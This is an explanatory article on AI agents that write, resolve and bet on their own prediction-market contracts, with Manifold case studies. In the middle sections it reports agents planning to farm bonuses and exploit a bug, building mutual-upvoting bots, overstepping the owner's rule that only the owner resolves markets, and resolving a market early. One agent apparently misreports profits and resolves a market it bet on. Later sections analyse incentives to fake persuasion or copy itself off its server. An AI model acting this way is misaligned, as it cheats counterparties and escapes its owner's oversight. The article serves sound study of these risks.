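# AI agents that write, resolve and trade on the same contracts

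## The three roles in a contract and why it matters who holds them

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election, the release of an economic statistic, a sports match or a move in the price of Bitcoin. Usually, a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Two of the best-known platforms are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) puts the two platforms' combined volume at about $24 billion in April 2026, up from under $5 billion seven months earlier.

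Each contract needs someone to write its terms, someone to declare what happened, and someone to take each side. On Kalshi, staff write the terms and declare the outcome, and customers trade. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do all three jobs at once, and the people who trade against it may not know that it does.

### What the price of a share measures

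When a share costs $0.30, a trader who gives the event a 40% chance expects to make $0.10 on it and buys, while a trader who gives it a 20% chance sells. Practitioners therefore read the price as a 30% probability, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives an argument for reading prices this way. Suppose a trader has wealth *y*, believes the event has probability *q*, faces a price π, and values money logarithmically, so that doubling one's wealth is worth the same to rich and poor. That trader buys *y*(*q* − π) / [π(1 − π)] shares, where a negative number means a sale. Since purchases must equal sales, π must equal the average *q* if wealth is unrelated to belief. If richer traders tend to hold higher or lower beliefs than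 others, the price is the wealth-weighted average of beliefs. With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the mean belief, typically by no more than a percentage point when beliefs span ten points, and by more near 0 and 1.

Evidence from Polymarket also suggests caution about very low and very high prices. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades and found that purchases below ten cents lost 19.3 cents on the dollar. However, the estimate is imprecise and becomes a small gain if every event is weighted equally.

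A share pays according to what somebody declares, so *q* is a belief about the declaration rather than the event. The difference usually doesn't matter, but *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a contract on Iran where it did. Traders pushed the price close to zero because they agreed that the rescue operation for an F-15E did not meet the terms, and the contract then resolved against them. They had the news right but misjudged how someone would apply a phrase in the contract to it.

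### Writer, resolver, trader

The writer chooses the question, the terms and the deadline. The resolution criteria are the written terms that define what counts as the event having happened, and good ones are hard to write. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, collects contracts that went wrong. In one, it was unclear whether finding debris from the Titan submersible counted as finding the submersible. Another was a bet on the colour of the drink that players pour over the Super Bowl's winning coach, and it was unclear which colour would win if they drenched him twice in different colours. These cases are ambiguous, meaning that a careful reader of the criteria could defend either resolution.

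In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) found formal disputes in only 0.31% of the 529,408 Polymarket contracts with a usable record, though those contracts carried 8.6% of the trading volume. The dispute rate varied with the contract's source and wording, both of which the writer chooses. It was 0.08% where a price feed on the blockchain settled the contract and 1.01% where the contract had no identifiable source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. These correlations don't prove that bad drafting causes disputes, since hard subjects attract hard wording, and the count presumably misses ambiguous cases that nobody thought worth disputing.

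Writers sometimes add to a contract after trading starts. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 clarifications from the creators of Polymarket contracts. Most came after the system had requested an answer and before anyone had proposed one. The counts do not show that any creator abused this, but a writer with a position could use a late clarification to shift the contract's criteria in their favor after seeing how the event was going to turn out.

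The resolver declares which outcome occurred and so decides who gets the money. Sometimes the contract's criteria leave nearly the whole decision to the resolver. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, excluded a contract about the ranking of AI models because the plausible leaderboards can disagree on a given day, and the operator's choice among them would settle the bet.

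A trader gains or loses by the outcome, but the market's operator ordinarily does not. On many blockchain platforms, anyone can pay $1 for one YES share and one NO share, exactly one of which will pay $1. The winners' payout is therefore always funded, and the operator is no richer whichever side wins. Rahman and colleagues point out that this leaves the operator financially indifferent to any fair payout. A resolver who buys shares, however, has a financial stake in which side wins.

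Outcome control is the further power to bring about or prevent the event itself. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, distinguishes it from interference with the verdict because the evidence and remedies differ. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who can bet on a vote and also influence it. Such a trader can win even if the resolver rules honestly.

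The best measurement of outcome control comes from a study unrelated to AI. Polymarket offered a contract on whether Bitcoin would rise over a five-minute window, and traders who held it bought or sold Bitcoin in the last ten seconds to push the price across its starting level. Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 accounts, which they identified by their gains, without proof of intent. In August 2026 Polymarket changed the terms to settle the contract on an average price, and soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. The accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The writer of a contract therefore also affects how much control traders have over its outcome.

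### The oracle problem

On a blockchain, the contract is usually a smart contract, a program that holds the traders' money and pays it out automatically when its conditions are met. This prevents the loser from refusing to pay, but it doesn't determine who won.

The first obstacle is technical. The program cannot look up facts itself because, as Kota explains, every computer on the network has to rerun it and reach the same result, and a query to an outside website could return different answers at different moments. The facts have to come from an oracle, which can be a person, a vote, a data feed or an AI model.

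Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, observes that a blockchain can protect a piece of data once someone has recorded it but cannot establish that it was true. A cryptographic proof can show that nobody altered a report on its way to the ledger, but not that the report was honest, so users still have to trust the reporter. Adding more reporters helps only if they are separate people, and anonymous reporters may all be one party using several fake identities, known as sybils.

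Caldarelli concludes that AI can filter sources and catch anomalies but still depends on inputs it cannot verify. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but reading the evidence better does not solve the most important part of the problem here, because a resolver that reads it perfectly may still have a reason to report something else.

### A resolver with 1,000 shares

Suppose a contract can end in a clear YES, a clear NO or an ambiguous outcome. An honest resolver splits the ambiguous cases evenly between YES and NO, while a resolver that holds YES shares settles all of them as YES.

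| Ending | Probability | Honest resolver declares YES | Resolver holding YES declares YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly YES | 0.2 | always | always |
| Clearly NO | 0.6 | never | never |
| Ambiguous | 0.2 | half the time | always |
| Overall chance that YES wins | | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Traders who expect the resolver to be honest will price YES at $0.30. The resolver buys 1,000 shares for $300 and wins with probability 0.4, so it expects to collect $400. The $100 of expected profit comes from whoever took the other side, and the resolver makes it without denying a clear fact.

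A resolver who also writes the terms can increase its expected profit by making an ambiguous ending more likely. If *a* is the probability of an ambiguous ending, the honest price is the chance of a clear YES plus *a*/2. The resolver's own chance of winning is the chance of a clear YES plus *a*, so its expected profit per share is *a*/2. A vaguer verb or a missing source could shift the probabilities of a clear YES, a clear NO and an ambiguous ending from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The honest price would still be $0.30, so traders who watch the price would see no change, but the resolver's expected profit on the same $300 would double to $200.

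If the other traders know that the resolver holds YES and will rule for itself, they will not sell below $0.40. At that price the resolver pays $400 for an expected payout of $400, so it has no expected profit. The harm then falls on everyone who uses the price as a forecast. Ten of the forty cents come from the resolver's interest, and an outsider cannot subtract them without knowing how wide the ambiguity is. The higher price also gives the resolver a reason to keep ruling for itself, since it would expect to lose ten cents a share if it paid $0.40 and then ruled fairly.

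This correction works only if traders know which side the resolver is on. Suppose they don't, and the price is *p*. The resolver can expect to make 0.40 − *p* per share by buying YES. A NO share costs 1 − *p* and wins with probability 0.8, so the expected profit from buying NO is *p* − 0.20. These two profits add up to 0.20 at any price, so the resolver can always expect to make at least ten cents per share on one side. At the corrected price of $0.40, a resolver that bought 1,000 NO shares would expect to make $200. Traders who cannot see the resolver's position therefore have no safe price to offer and can only stay out.

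### What would deter it

A resolver that cares only about money will rule honestly if the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of detection times what it would then lose. The loss has two parts, the bond (money it has deposited and would forfeit) and the future income that would stop:

gain < chance of detection × (bond + future income lost)

In the example, the resolver has an incentive to favour itself when the outcome is ambiguous. Its 1,000 shares then pay $1,000 if it does and $500 on average if it does not, a gain of $500. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the bond and the lost income must together exceed $5,000 to deter this, more than sixteen times the original stake.

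The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) applied it to officials who might take bribes and included bonds among the remedies. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites Gary Becker's earlier point that the cheapest deterrent pairs a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. Nechepurenko's paper on manipulation has a fuller version, in which the cheat also bears the direct cost of the act and the cost of moving the price. A resolver's direct cost is close to nothing because it only has to pick an answer.

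The weak term is the chance of detection. One self-serving verdict in an ambiguous case looks exactly like half the verdicts of an honest resolver. Only a run of them gives the game away: an honest resolver would favour its own side ten times out of ten about once in 1,024 tries. Even then, someone has to know what it held each time. (Auction theorists have studied a harder case, in which the operator can break the rules and no participant could ever tell.)

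A market can also pay resolvers to report honestly. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) let a panel of resolvers hold shares, set the payout of each share to the fraction of the panel that reports YES, and reward each member for matching a randomly chosen colleague. If the other members report honestly, a member does best by reporting honestly too, provided the scale of the reward is at least 2*n*/(*m*δ), where *n* is the number of shares the member holds and *m* is the size of the panel. δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly one member's reading of the evidence predicts another's. It is lower when the question is vague, so the reward must be larger for vague questions, which are also the ones where cheating pays. For a member of a panel of ten who holds 1,000 shares, the reward scale must be at least $200 when the question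 is perfectly clear and about $667 when δ is 0.3.

### What an AI agent changes

A person who ran a betting pool among friends could do everything described so far. An AI agent changes the quantities.

A single AI agent can write a contract, resolve it and trade on it, and some platforms already let one account do all three. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine learning can now build every function of a market. In the paper's simulation, tuning those functions together instead of separately raised a market objective by 79%. The paper still argues for keeping adjudication independent, because an operator that profits from trading and also controls the verdict can increase its total reward by settling falsely.

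The agent can also run thousands of contracts. At $100 each, 1,000 contracts like the one above would bring in $100,000, and none is large enough to be worth an investigation. Doing this under one name would be reckless, because about 200 of the contracts would end ambiguously and all 200 verdicts would favour the same party. But accounts are easy to open, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe caution that one person may already trade through several on Polymarket. An agent that spreads its 200 verdicts over 200 accounts leaves no pattern for anyone to notice, and it has no future income to lose from an account it plans to abandon.

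Copies of the agent can fill the remaining roles. One copy can trade while another resolves, and a third can sit on the panel as the member whose agreement earns the reward. Freeman and colleagues assume that the resolvers are distinct and verified, but concede that nobody can tell whether several trades come from the same trader. Chen and colleagues would count agreement among copies of one agent as a single source, which is sensible if someone can identify the copies. The bond is the only term in the deterrence condition that copying doesn't weaken, because every new account would have to post another one.

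## AI agents that ran their own markets on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market site where people bet play money called mana (M$). Any account can open a market, trade in it and declare the result, and no moderator has to approve the question first. In early 2026, AI agents on at least two accounts were opening markets and betting there. They could take all three roles in the same market and trade against humans, though nobody could lose real money to them.

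### Three agents with one account

In February 2026, one user put three instances of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that month, on an otherwise empty server. Each ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model browse websites, write and run software, and manage files. The three could message and wake one another, and they regularly received an automatic broadcast with the time and an instruction to keep going. They had separate accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but shared a Manifold account that the user had to open for them. After about two weeks, the user estimated that human messages made up roughly a ten-millionth of what the agents read.

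The shared account was almost certainly CalibratedGhosts, although the evidence is circumstantial. CalibratedGhosts describes itself as three Claude Opus 4.6 agents and was active on the same days. It also ran a market about DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, while the three agents were planning to advertise a DOGE market.

CalibratedGhosts wrote terms that looked careful, but it got basic facts wrong. In *Will Anthropic release Claude 5 Opus (or equivalent next-gen flagship)* (2026), it correctly dated the launch of Opus 4.6 to February 5, 2026, then claimed in a comment that the model had come out in April 2025. Other users corrected its dates several times. When the price was 35%, it argued that the true probability was closer to 20–25%, but after traders had moved the price to 71%, it wrote that this felt about right. It also conceded that "next-generation" was vague, since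 a Claude 4.7 might come first, and as the creator it would have had to decide whether that model counted.

CalibratedGhosts opened *Will Elon Musk officially leave his role at DOGE* at 40%, asking whether Musk would leave before the midterm elections of November 2026, although he had already left in May 2025. The creator also commented that Musk showed no sign of leaving. Nearly a year after his departure, another bot pointed out the mistake, argued that the market should resolve YES and bet on YES, but the market was still open at 63%. The literal terms support resolving YES, though someone who thought the question was about a future departure might cancel the market and refund everyone. Only four accounts had traded, for a total of M$98.

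### The plan to earn M$1,000

The owner then gave the agents the goal of making M$1,000 in profit within a week and rising from the bronze to the gold league in Manifold's rankings. By then, the account had created eight markets and held 33 positions. One instance wrote a long plan that relied partly on the M$3 bonus Manifold paid creators for each new person who bet on one of their markets. Under the plan, the agents would open one or two markets a day on current news, advertise them on Moltbook and link to them from popular markets.

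The plan put bonus income at M$300 to M$500, but its target of 50 new bettors would bring in only M$150. Opening a market cost at least M$100, so a market needed 34 new bettors for the bonuses alone to cover the cost, and the one on Claude 5 eventually drew 21.

The scheme made more sense as a way to climb the league table, however. According to the agent, which had read Manifold's source code, an account's score included the bonuses but not the cost of opening markets. A creator could therefore lose mana on a market and still rise in the rankings. This rewards creators for writing questions that attract many people, whether or not the questions can be resolved cleanly.

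The agent also found that the league did not count trades an account made with itself or bets it placed on its own market in the first hour. Manifold evidently expected creators to trade on their own markets and had blocked the crudest ways of profiting from doing so.

The plan's worst proposal was to look for a bug that might let the account collect the same gift of mana twice. The plan did not include resolving the account's own markets in its favour, even though only realized profits counted toward the league and a creator who holds shares can realize a profit by declaring the result.

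The agents never carried out the plan. Just after the agent finished it, the session outgrew the amount of text the language model could work with at one time, so Claude Code replaced the earlier part with a summary. The instance that took over read the plan and refused to follow it. It objected to the bug, the mass commenting and the markets opened purely for bonuses, and said that play money did not excuse any of this.

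The owner saw the same contrast when instances were asked to pose as the elected government of Moltbook. A fresh instance raised concerns about dishonesty, while one that had been running for a long time called the idea brilliant. Two of the agents built a program that automatically upvoted each other's posts, and the third, when it came online, asked to be left out. Once the agents had convinced themselves to do something dubious, they tended to describe Moltbook or Manifold as just a game. They seemed to believe this, because they later posted openly about the upvoting program.

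### A market resolved too early

One of the three agents resolved a market YES before the event had happened, apparently because it counted Opus 4.6, the model it was running on, as the release the market was about. The market on Claude 5 fits this description. If that was the market, the agent overlooked the terms its own account had written, which required a model later than Opus 4.6.

After other wrong resolutions, the owner gave the agents a list of rules. One rule was that only the owner would resolve markets. The agents followed the rules for a while and then forgot them. The owner told them to write the rules down and check the list, but they eventually forgot to check it. Resolving markets was now formally the owner's job, but the agents still had the password and could resolve markets themselves.

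### Terminator2 and the profitable portfolio

Terminator2, labeled "AGENT" on Manifold and also known there as Claudius Maximus, used the same model but worked alone. By its own description, it runs about every 20 minutes, reads a digest of prices and alerts prepared by other programs, and decides whether to trade. Its human builder supplies the infrastructure and occasional direction.

The market-listing site Accrue showed 40 of Terminator2's markets in June 2026. Many were about things anyone can look up, such as fuel prices, share prices and tennis results. All nine of the resolved markets on prices and sports stood within a percentage point of 0% or 100%, so traders probably had little doubt about how they would resolve. A few were about Terminator2 itself, including a "Convince the Machine" series in which people tried to talk it into something.

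Terminator2 left more to its own judgment in its market on AI traders, *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*. It promised to resolve YES if someone presented credible evidence that an autonomous agent had made a return of more than 10% by the end of 2026, but reserved the final decision for itself. The agent needed at least ten positions and a public track record. Terminator2 disclosed that it was such an agent, with 12 positions, and wrote that it therefore had "skin in the game".

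It also bought M$10 of YES and announced the purchase in a comment. If it paid the opening price of 45%, it stood to gain about M$12. That is too little to tempt anyone to resolve the market dishonestly, but the same rules would have allowed a much larger bet.

The words "credible" and "autonomous" were difficult to interpret. A trader soon asked whether another bot, Dagonet, already met the terms. Terminator2 replied that Dagonet was the strongest candidate, but that someone would first have to separate its trading profit from loans and bonuses and show that no human was directing it. Manifold's software added a summary of this reply to the terms on February 11. Terminator2 already held YES, so the clarification made its own bet harder to win.

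But in the same discussion, the agent argued that the price should be fairly high and called a rise to 84% well justified. Any trader may talk up a position, but when the trader will also resolve the market, others have good reason to treat its opinion of the price as a hint about how it will rule.

By June the market had resolved, with 14 traders and a price of 94%. Accrue does not give the result, but it was very probably YES, the side Terminator2 had bought. The terms gave agents until December 31 to qualify, so nobody could have known by June that the answer was NO.

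That verdict may well have been correct. In the essay *The Observer Trades* (2026), Terminator2 reported a return of 413% over 18 days and called itself "the existence proof" for its own market. But its bookkeeping gives some reason for caution. The essay reports a profit of M$960 on a market about AI releases in February, while the agent's website lists M$960 as the amount it had staked on that market. Either the profit happened to equal the stake or the agent mistook the stake for a profit. Such a mistake would matter because the main difficulty in its own market was verifying profits.

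A second market would better test Terminator2's honesty. The agent created a market on whether an AI agent would discover and report a new security vulnerability in 2026, and it bet on NO. By June the price of YES had reached 90%. If Terminator2 still holds its NO shares, it will lose mana by resolving the market to YES, as most traders expect. Terminator2 denied that it had a conflict of interest "in the traditional sense" and said it was instead entangled with the outcome, because it might find such a vulnerability itself. It did not address the more ordinary conflict of deciding the result of its own bet.

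### M$960 on one person's judgment

Terminator2 knew this danger from trading on the AI releases market, which someone else had created. It had started with M$1,000, and over time it put M$960 into ten different answers on that market. Each bet looked sound by itself, but all ten depended on how one creator would rule, and Terminator2 wrote that it did not see this until it counted them. It now puts no more than M$300 into any one market.

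The arithmetic supports the cap. If ten independent bets each have a 90% chance of winning, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. Adding a 2% chance that the creator misjudges or cheats on the whole market raises the chance of losing everything to about one in fifty. A trader can reduce that risk by spreading money over more creators, but not by betting on more answers in the same market. People who bet on Terminator2's own markets face the same risk, since Terminator2 could also misjudge or cheat.

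### Manifold's case for letting creators judge

Manifold's founders conceded in their launch announcement, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, that a market's creator could decide the outcome dishonestly. Their example of a good use was a market on whether a date would go well, which only someone on the date can judge.

James Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, recalls that almost everyone they consulted thought the idea was crazy. His first argument for it is that nobody has to approve a question, which had let users create more than 130,000 markets by the time he wrote, including over 1,000 on AI safety. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, moderators review each question before it opens, and most vague questions need substantial editing first. Many people would not go to that trouble, so their questions would never get a forecast.

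Grugett also argues that a bet needs two willing parties, and that anyone who dislikes a creator's rulings can stop betting in that creator's markets, or, as he puts it, "vote with your feet". He accepts that some creators act in bad faith and that Manifold has had to ban some users, but he thinks the system largely works.

Accuracy figures cannot settle whether he is right. A critic had cited Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between forecasts and results, so lower is better. Metaculus scored 0.111 and Manifold 0.168. Grugett conceded that Metaculus does better and attributed part of the difference to Manifold's personal questions, which are harder to forecast. But a Brier score is calculated from the declared result, even if that result is wrong, so a creator's dishonest ruling improves the score if traders expected it.

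Manifold's guidelines also allow moderators to reverse a resolution when everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment but must not change the result. A creator who gains a lot from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. For a repeat offence, moderators cancel the market if it was ambiguous and report the creator for a possible fine or ban.

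These rules handle gross errors well. If an agent declares that a release has happened when it hasn't, its resolution will probably be reversed. The rules offer less protection in ambiguous cases, where each new account gets only a warning for its first offence.

### Traders who discount for the judge

Some users thought it was a mistake for creators to bet on markets they would resolve. One objected to a market on whether an organization would win a lawsuit if it brought one, because the human creator was buying YES and would also decide the result. The creator answered that Manifold encouraged creators to bet on their own markets, and that every change to the criteria so far had made YES less likely. The critic, who worked at a company that sold market data and faced strict limits on personal trading, replied that anything similar in a real-money market would almost certainly be illegal.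 When someone invited the critic to bet, the critic said they would have done so if the creator had not been betting.

That trader stayed out altogether, but others will trade at a better price. Suppose a trader is 99% sure of YES, and a share that pays a dollar if the market resolves YES costs 90 cents. If there is a 10% chance that the creator will declare NO regardless, the share is worth only about 89 cents and the trader should not buy it. The market then stays at 90% even though everyone who has studied the question is nearly certain. The fear had some basis. In a discussion of the 2022 essay *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one experienced user wrote that some resolvers on Manifold had a history of favouring their own positions.

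In 2024, as it prepared to let users win cash, Manifold promised much tighter resolution rules "to eliminate abuse", in an announcement that Astral Codex Ten reproduced. Creators would usually lose the power to cancel a market, because traders had been cashing out profits before a cancellation could reverse them.

Creators can also give up one of their roles, as some humans have. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* trades on the market and has a $1,000 side bet on NO, but lets three judges, agreed on beforehand by both sides, decide the result. In Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, where the result could depend on the creator's opinion, the creator promised not to trade. Terminator2 could have appointed judges or promised not to trade without paying anything.

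### Whether reputation restrains an agent

Grugett's argument assumes that market creators care whether traders come back. That is reasonable for a person with one account and a good memory, but it fits the three agents badly. An agent that has forgotten the rule against resolving markets may just as easily forget why its reputation matters. Traders can still punish the account afterwards, but this deters only an agent that remembers the risk when it resolves a market.

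Forgetting can also help. The instance that refused the profit plan had lost most of the conversation leading up to it. The owner's observations suggest that long sessions make an agent less scrupulous. If so, a fresh instance may be a fairer judge than one that has spent two weeks trying to win, but a few anecdotes about one model are not enough to establish this.

Traders can learn less from an agent's record than from a person's. Three instances shared the CalibratedGhosts account, and each one's behavior depended on how long it had been running. A trader who had seen newly started instances resolve ten markets fairly would still know little about how the account would resolve the next one if the instance responsible had already convinced itself that Manifold was just a game.

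Better notes are only a partial remedy. Terminator2 had drawn 86 rules from its mistakes and checked them in every cycle, so it had a more reliable memory than the three agents. It still lost M$429 betting against the release of a new model, GPT-5.4. It never sold, even though its own estimate of the chance that it would lose rose from 20% to 92% and its tools raised every alarm.

Banned agents can start again under a new name and lose little. The three agents' account was worth about M$1,700, and Manifold offers newcomers M$1,000, so after a ban they would have lost roughly M$700 and whatever following they had. They needed their owner to open the account, which is a real obstacle as long as the owner is honest.

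One Manifold user proposed resolution bonds, a remedy that does not rely on a creator's past. A creator would deposit mana when opening a market and forfeit it for a bad resolution. Unknown creators could post large bonds until they had earned a reputation. One commenter thought bonds would become necessary as bots grew more active, while another preferred to keep the system simple and admit openly where it relied on trust.

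The bonds would have to be large. With the one-in-ten chance of detection assumed earlier, a bond of about M$1,670 would deter a creator who had bet M$100 on YES at 30 cents and had no reputation to lose. Posting that bond for a single market with a modest bet would take nearly everything the three agents owned.

Someone must also decide whether a resolution was bad. The proposal suggests a vote of the market's traders, a judge named in advance, or a second market on whether the first one resolved fairly. It acknowledges that in a vote, the traders with the most popular position could outvote an honest creator and take the bond.

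### Errors and self-serving verdicts

Most of the problems in these two deployments were mistakes. CalibratedGhosts asked about a resignation that had already happened, and one of the three agents declared that a release had happened when it had not. Neither mistake obviously benefited anyone. The plan to farm bonuses was self-serving, but it abused the role of writer rather than resolver, and another instance stopped it. Terminator2 probably resolved a question in favour of its own bet, though most traders expected the same answer.

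The shares a resolver held at the time separate an error from a self-serving verdict. If the three agents' account had owned YES shares when one of them resolved too early, the same confusion about Opus 4.6 would have paid them, and traders on the other side could not have told it from theft. The agent's own explanation would not have helped much, since these agents seemed to believe their rationalizations.

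A larger number of verdicts would be more informative. Manifold publishes betting histories, so anyone could compare verdicts with positions for an agent that has resolved a few hundred markets under one name. The three agents had created eight markets when they wrote their plan.

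## Contracts on events that a party can bring about

Traders can catch an agent lying about an event by comparing its verdicts with its bets. This doesn't work if the agent made the event happen, because its verdict is then true. A party's control over an outcome can be slight, as when one of many voters bets on an election, or complete, as when a contract is about what its own creator will decide. The two best-documented cases involve human resolvers and Bitcoin traders, but the AI agent Terminator2 has run markets about itself whose outcomes it fully controlled.

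### A creator who promised to resist

In spring 2025, after an update briefly made ChatGPT excessively flattering, people argued online about whether AI could become superhumanly persuasive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, half-jokingly proposed testing this with a market that its creator must resolve NO unless an AI persuades them to resolve it YES. The author of Manifold's weekly newsletter opened a similar market, but let the site's users do the persuading to get a human benchmark first.

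The terms allowed any method short of violence or other crimes. The creator promised to try very hard to resolve NO and said they would probably disclose any bribes. The market ran until the end of June 2025 and drew a couple of hundred traders. Looking back, the creator thought they had started with about a 20% chance of giving in.

Traders first threatened to leave the creator bad ratings, and the creator publicly refused to negotiate. Offers of mana failed because the creator already had plenty. Other users said that if the answer was NO, they would eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans, give money to a politician's re-election campaign, or cut off their own toes. Some offers were friendlier, such as cat pictures and a huge game of hide-and-seek at a conference. One man said he would buy supplies for an orphanage in Vietnam if the answer was YES, or spend the money on drugs if it was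 NO.

The creator eventually conceded that $10,000 in donations that nobody would otherwise have made would be enough for a YES resolution. On the last day, several traders pledged much less than that to charity, while the creator, short of sleep, went to bed early. The next morning, the creator still resolved the market YES. The donors kept their promises and gave about $4,000, though the creator guessed that they might have given half of it anyway.

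Money was only part of the pressure on the creator. One trader wrote to them every day, alternating between aggression and apology. He used AI to write the messages and to search the creator's online history for personal details. When the two met at a forecasting meetup, he turned out to be pleasant. He also had a side bet with his son on the result, which the creator counted among the most persuasive things anyone had told them.

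A reader objected that an experiment whose result can be bought for $4,000 provides little evidence about persuasion, and that someone who had held out would have drawn the opposite lesson. This is a good objection to using the market as a benchmark, but for anyone considering trading in such a market, the price of the verdict is the most important fact about it.

### What the shares paid people to do

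A trader here could buy YES and then try to influence the creator, whereas in most markets traders profit by knowing more than others. Someone who holds *n* YES shares and raises the chance of YES by Δ gains *n*Δ on average, so the effort is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

The donors in this case gave dollars and won play money, so the payoff on their shares can't explain why they donated. They presumably enjoyed the game and liked the charities. A real-money market would have added a financial motive.

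The pledges also cost donors less than they appeared to. A donor who promises to pay only after a YES owes nothing otherwise, and one who already planned to give to that charity can add the condition at no extra cost.

The creator's main conclusion was that the harder one side tried to persuade, the harder the other pushed back. The design of the contract gives some reason to expect this. Every YES share has a matching NO share, so each side as a whole stands to win the same amount. With 1,000 pairs of $1 shares, each side could pay up to $1,000 for the verdict. But if one person holds all the YES shares and a hundred people hold ten NO shares each, the lone holder can make an offer without anyone else's help, while the hundred would have to pool their money, and each would prefer that the others paid.

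Another objection to the thermostat was that pressure can lead to more pressure. When one person urges a friend to drink, for example, others join in. The rush of pledges on the last day looks more like this, since people who saw that YES might win had more reason to add their own offers.

### Convince the Machine

Terminator2 made itself the target in its "Convince the Machine" series, in which people tried to change its opinions or get it to do something it was trying not to do. Accrue lists these markets among others, with the prices at which they ended:

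| Number in series | Question | Traders | Final price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLMs have consciousness | 131 | 17% |
| 2 | A mind created our universe | 31 | 10% |
| 3 | Humans have consciousness | 31 | 91% |
| 7 | Someone gets the agent to post a spiral emoji | 7 | 99% |
| 8 | The same | 4 | 99% |
| 9 | The same | 46 | 1% |
| 10 | Someone tricks the agent into sending them exactly M$1,000 | 54 | 1% |

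People liked these markets. Of the 40 on the list, the three with the most traders all came from this series.

The questions about consciousness and the universe ended well away from 0% and 100%. Terminator2 may have paid out according to the probability it assigned to each claim at the end, or the figures may be the last prices before it resolved each question YES or NO. Either way, traders were predicting what the agent would declare after people had argued with it, so the 17% is evidence about Terminator2 and the people arguing with it, and very weak evidence about whether language models are conscious.

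The emoji markets also favored the persuaders because they needed to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds. A trader with NO shares can warn the agent but cannot undo a post, so opposing traders can't correct the outcome afterward. The agent appears, from the prices, to have given in twice and then resisted a much larger group. It may have learned from the first two losses, since it writes itself rules after mistakes, or it may have made the terms stricter.

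AI can also do the persuading. The creator of the 2025 market concluded that leading models were not yet superhumanly persuasive. A year later, *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) discussed research on AI that can out-persuade human experts. The researchers thought such AI might concentrate influence among the powerful or, if it became cheap, help small charities and people without lawyers. Cheap persuasion would help both sides in a market like the 2025 one, but it would mostly help the attackers in the emoji markets.

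### If the target also trades

A resolver whose own decision is the event controls the outcome completely. If YES costs *p*, the resolver can buy YES, decide to be persuaded and make 1 − *p* per share, or buy NO, remain unpersuaded and make *p*. The larger of these profits is always at least fifty cents. For the resolver in the earlier example, which had discretion in only a fifth of cases, the minimum was ten cents.

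The creator of the 2025 market had in mind a 20% chance of YES. At that price, 1,000 YES shares in a dollar market would cost $200 and pay $1,000 if the market resolved YES. To collect, the creator would only have to pretend to be persuaded, and the traders on the other side could not tell the pretense from a real change of mind. Nothing suggests that this creator pretended.

Buying NO instead would give a resolver a reason to keep its promise to resist. A resolver with 1,000 NO shares loses $1,000 by giving in, so a bribe has to exceed that. But the resolver would then reject good arguments as well as bad ones, so the market would no longer test persuasion. A resolver can also promise not to trade, as the creator of Manifold's *Will multiple credible sources claim GPT-5 is sentient?* did, but that does not stop other people from offering bribes.

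In the market on sending M$1,000, an agent could profit by faking its own defeat. Suppose it bought 2,000 YES shares at M$0.10 each, for M$200, and then let a stranger trick it into making the transfer. It would lose M$1,000 on the transfer and collect M$2,000 on the shares, for a profit of M$800. If the stranger were a fake identity run by the agent, the transfer would cost nothing and the profit would be M$1,800. The final price of 1% suggests that Terminator2 did not do this, though Accrue does not show whether Terminator2 held shares.

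The same incentive can apply to more serious acts. Terminator2 also opened a market on whether it would copy itself off its cloud server before 2027, and YES stood at 7% in June 2026. An agent that bought YES at that price would make 93 cents a share by escaping, while an agent holding NO would profit if it didn't escape. Terminator2's bet that no AI agent would report a new security vulnerability gave it a small reason not to report any it found.

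### How large a position has to be

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and a trader can make it certain by spending $400. If the trader already holds *n* YES shares that each pay $1 if the event happens, doing so raises their expected payout by 0.8*n* dollars, so they have an incentive to interfere once *n* exceeds 500. They may have bought the shares honestly, long before thinking of interfering.

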